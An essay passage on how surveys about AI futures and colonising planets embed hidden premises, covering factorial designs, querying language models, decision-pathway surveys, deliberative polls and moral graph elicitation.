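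The 2×2 design needs fewer respondents than two separate experiments would, because every respondent counts in both comparisons. With 195 people per version (780 in total), each side of each comparison has 390. Suppose the following shares choose "build the homes" (the figures are invented).

| | Planets left as they are | Planets used up |
|---|---|---|
| Many more people born | 62% | 44% |
| Same number born | 52% | 34% |

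The prospect of more people raises support by 10 points, and using up the planets lowers it by 18, so both premises matter to some respondents. But 52% would build the homes even if no extra people were born. They may believe that more happy people make a future better, but they evidently didn't need that belief to say yes. An analyst who had used only the top left version could easily have reported that 62% want to create more happy lives.

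The 10 points are a net change. The extra lives may have led 10% of people to switch to "build", or they may have led 15% to switch to it and 5% to switch away because they disliked the idea of a bigger population. If both figures on the right were 34%, adding people would affect answers only when the planets survive. That would be consistent with respondents welcoming new lives but refusing to destroy planets for them. Detecting a 10-point difference *between effects* would take about 3,100 people, four times as many as before.

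Respondents then answer two open questions, "Why did you choose that answer?" and "Was anything in the description hard to believe?" Someone who would build the homes "in case something happens to Earth" might be content with a handful of stars, and someone who objects that "AI always goes wrong" has rejected something the description asked them to assume. The people who sort these reasons shouldn't know which version each respondent read.

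The main comparison should include people who doubted the scenario. If more people disbelieve one version than another, dropping the doubters leaves groups that differ in more than what they read. A researcher can report the results for believers separately, with a warning that the groups may not be comparable.

The design does not test other premises. Researchers could, for example, randomly replace "a thousand" with "a billion" to distinguish linear from bounded views. Another group could answer the original question, which would show how much the whole redesign changes the result, but not which change was responsible.

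### Putting the redesign to a language model

A researcher can't simply replace the 780 people with 780 answers from a model. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, 390 repetitions contain no more information than one. Even if its answers vary, repeating a text shows only how the model responds to that text, but the researcher wants to know how it responds to the premise.

It is better to write many paraphrases of each version and treat them as the sample. If the researcher collects m answers per paraphrase, and answers to the same paraphrase correlate at ρ, then N answers are worth only about

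N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 39 paraphrases, 10 answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, the 390 answers are worth about 71. Conclusions about language models in general require many models as well.

A model can answer all four versions in separate conversations without remembering the others, whereas a person who had read one would recognize the next. The researcher can therefore compare the four versions within each paraphrase, which removes much of the variation due to wording. Researchers should present each paraphrase with the options in every order and in several deployment contexts, since order and context can both affect models' answers. They should also record refusals as a separate category.

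A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, but researchers can test it. If a model's stated reason for opposing building is that the planets would be lost, researchers can reword the question so that the planets survive and check whether the answer changes. The same test is worth running with people, who can also be wrong about their own reasons.

### Decision pathways

Some premises emerge only when a researcher follows up on a person's answers. *Decision-Pathway Surveys* (Gregory, Flynn and colleagues, 1997) introduced a way to do this in a structured survey, where each answer determines the next question. A person's path through the questions shows which trade-offs they accept and some of their reasons.

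Their example is the 1994 survey that Johnson and colleagues describe in detail. The researchers used focus groups to anticipate how people would reason, then wrote 25 questions that formed 13 routes. Each respondent answered six to nine questions. Of the 303 members of the public who began, 213 supported controlling unwanted plants after replanting. The interviewer told these 213 that forest managers recommended spraying herbicide from the air, and only 42 agreed. The others then heard about purple loosestrife, an invasive weed that could destroy native plants. After that, 102 accepted some use of herbicide, 94 of them only if workers applied it from the ground, and 65 still refused.

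A single question about herbicides would have concealed these conditions. The routes also exposed a premise in the opening question. People who supported controlling plants but refused herbicides scored even higher on environmental values than people who rejected any control. Johnson and colleagues think this is partly because the opening question took the logging for granted. Many environmentalists were apparently willing to manage a forest that loggers had already disturbed, but their "yes" didn't mean that they approved of managing forests in general, let alone of cutting them down.

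A serious weakness of the method is that later questions can change people's views as well as reveal them. About two-thirds of those who supported controlling plants came to accept herbicides, and a third of these withdrew their support after learning more about the risks and the alternatives. Nobody was told about the risks before the weed, so we can't tell how much the order affected the final result. Robin Gregory, Terre Satterfield and Ariel Hasell later used decision pathways to study attitudes to climate engineering. According to *Researchers explore the use of decision pathways to inform climate engineering policies* (2016), they found consistent support for mostly natural measures such as planting forests, but acknowledged that they had no control group. Giving a random group a conventional survey would have shown what the pathways added.

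Another premise of a pathway survey is that its routes cover the ways people think. In Ontario, four of the 13 routes had at most one person each, while three had about 60 each. Some people on the popular routes may have had reasons that none of the answers captured.

### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin proposed deliberative polling in 1988. Researchers survey a random sample of people and invite them to a meeting, often a weekend long. The participants read briefing materials that advocates of different positions have checked for balance, discuss the issue in moderated small groups, and question competing experts. Then they answer the original survey again.

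Texas electricity companies held eight such polls in the late 1990s. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to over 80%. So many participants' first answers probably depended on beliefs about energy that changed over the weekend. The before-and-after figures can't show which beliefs changed, or whether the briefing, the experts or the other participants changed them. A control group that takes both surveys but doesn't attend the weekend can at least rule out the influence of the news.

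For AI futures, a deliberative poll could tell participants what a digital mind is supposed to be and let them hear from people who disagree about whether it could feel anything. The method adds the premise that the briefing is fair, which is harder to ensure here than for electricity, because an engineer can estimate the cost of a wind farm but no expert can look up what an untouched galaxy is worth. Whoever writes the briefing also has to choose between words like "unused" and "pristine", so the premises in a question can end up in the briefing instead.

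### Moral graphs

With moral graph elicitation, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to get from people's first reactions to the values behind them. They tested it with 500 Americans and three questions that users might ask ChatGPT, one of them from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The process has five steps:

1. A chatbot asks the participant what an AI should consider in its reply. If the participant offers a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made, or people they admire, and what mattered in those cases.
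2. The chatbot writes a "values card", a short list of what the participant pays attention to for its own sake, and the participant can edit it.
3. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one participant's value to another's.
4. Other participants say whether the person in the story has become wiser. If most say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second for that type of situation.
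5. An algorithm originally designed for ranking web pages identifies the values with the most support, counting indirect support as well as direct votes.

Values cards help when one word has several meanings. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards for "honesty": one about stating how strong the evidence is, one about avoiding misunderstandings, and one about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. Two people who both ask for honesty could find out from their cards that they want different things.

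Nearly all participants (97%) arrived at a card, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The process also scored better than a simpler one in which similar samples voted on each other's statements, so politeness or enjoyment of the attention probably doesn't fully explain these answers.

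The stories are a bigger problem. The researchers told GPT-4 to make each change of values seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. One could test this by showing a random half of participants a story in which the change goes the other way. If most people in each half approved of the story they saw, the arrow would reflect GPT-4's writing more than participants' values. The existing graph contains only one small cycle, but a cycle can appear only if GPT-4 has written stories that point in conflicting directions, so this is weak evidence against the worry.

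The interviews can also remove a premise instead of exposing it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) presents filtering out ideological slogans as a strength of the method, but a slogan can contain a claim that matters. Suppose one person says "Machines can't feel" and another says "Digital people are people". If asked what they pay attention to when they help someone, both might say they notice whether the person is in pain. They would get the same card and still disagree about whether deleting a digital mind harms anyone. An AI that learned only the shared value would have no basis for choosing between their views.

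### Whether the cure adds premises of its own

One objection to all these methods is that extra questions bring extra premises. "Why did you choose that answer?" presupposes that there was a reason, and a person who ticked a box at random may invent one. Vignettes need stipulations, which respondents can reject. But the added premises do less harm if they differ from the original ones. If the 2×2 design, the written reasons and a set of interviews all suggest that respondents want a refuge from disaster, the finding no longer depends on any single premise about how people answer. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share a flaw. If all three use the same English-speaking volunteers, their agreement doesn't show what anyone else thinks.

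Explanations can also persuade. Someone who had never thought about untouched planets may begin to care about them because a researcher mentioned them. Researchers can measure this effect by giving the explanation to a random half of respondents, and they can limit it by describing the disagreement ("Some people think..., others think...") instead of arguing for a side. Leaving out the explanation isn't neutral either, since respondents who hear nothing about the planets will rely on their own assumptions.

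More people drop out of longer surveys. In Ontario, 17 of the 303 respondents didn't finish the pathway questions. If half of the remaining 286 had supported a policy, the share among all 303 could have been anywhere from 47% to 53%, depending on the views of the other 17. That range is tolerable, but those 17 had already agreed to a long telephone interview, and many more people might drop out of an online survey about distant galaxies. To reduce dropout, researchers can ask everyone the main question and give each follow-up to a random subset. They then learn less about each respondent but just as much about how common a premise is, provided the subsets are large enough.

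The most serious objection is that reflective answers may be no more authentic than quick ones. A person who says that destroying a planet is wrong, then changes their mind after an hour with a clever moderator, may understand the issue better or may just have lost an argument. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, accept that people often construct their preferences when asked, and argue that standard valuation questions are too demanding for respondents. They want researchers to work like architects, who help to build something sound, rather than archaeologists, who dig up what is already there. On this view, it makes little sense to ask which answer reflects a preference the person already had.

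Researchers can still ask which answer suits a given purpose. Quick answers are probably better for predicting how the public will react to a headline about AI in space. Considered answers seem better for instructions that an AI might follow for centuries, because people are less likely to regret them after learning more. Researchers can check this by showing respondents both of their answers a few weeks later and asking which one they stand by. That reply would also depend on the conditions under which it was given, but a preference that people disown within a month is a poor basis for a permanent decision.

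### Whether disclosure is enough

If every question has premises, researchers can at least disclose them. A reader who knows that respondents had to assume a trustworthy AI won't mistake their answers for trust in today's companies. But a note in the methods section reaches readers after the survey is over, when respondents can no longer object to the premises. It may also never reach an AI system, because a developer who turns "62% would build the homes" into training examples will probably keep the preference and leave out the note.

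Most premises don't even need a note. "How old are you?" presupposes that the respondent has an age, which nobody disputes. A premise deserves attention if the reported conclusion would be wrong without it and a substantial number of respondents might reject it. The premise "Untouched planets serve no purpose" in the question about filling the universe meets both conditions. The researcher should vary such a premise, ask about it, or report a narrower conclusion that doesn't need it. If a premise is too expensive to test, it is reasonable as a last resort only to disclose it, as long as respondents learn of it before they answer and have an option to reject it.

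This standard is demanding but achievable, because it applies to particular conclusions, not to the questions themselves. A researcher who can't find out whether people would trust an AI with a thousand stars can still report how many would build the homes if the AI worked as described, and how many said they couldn't imagine it working that way.
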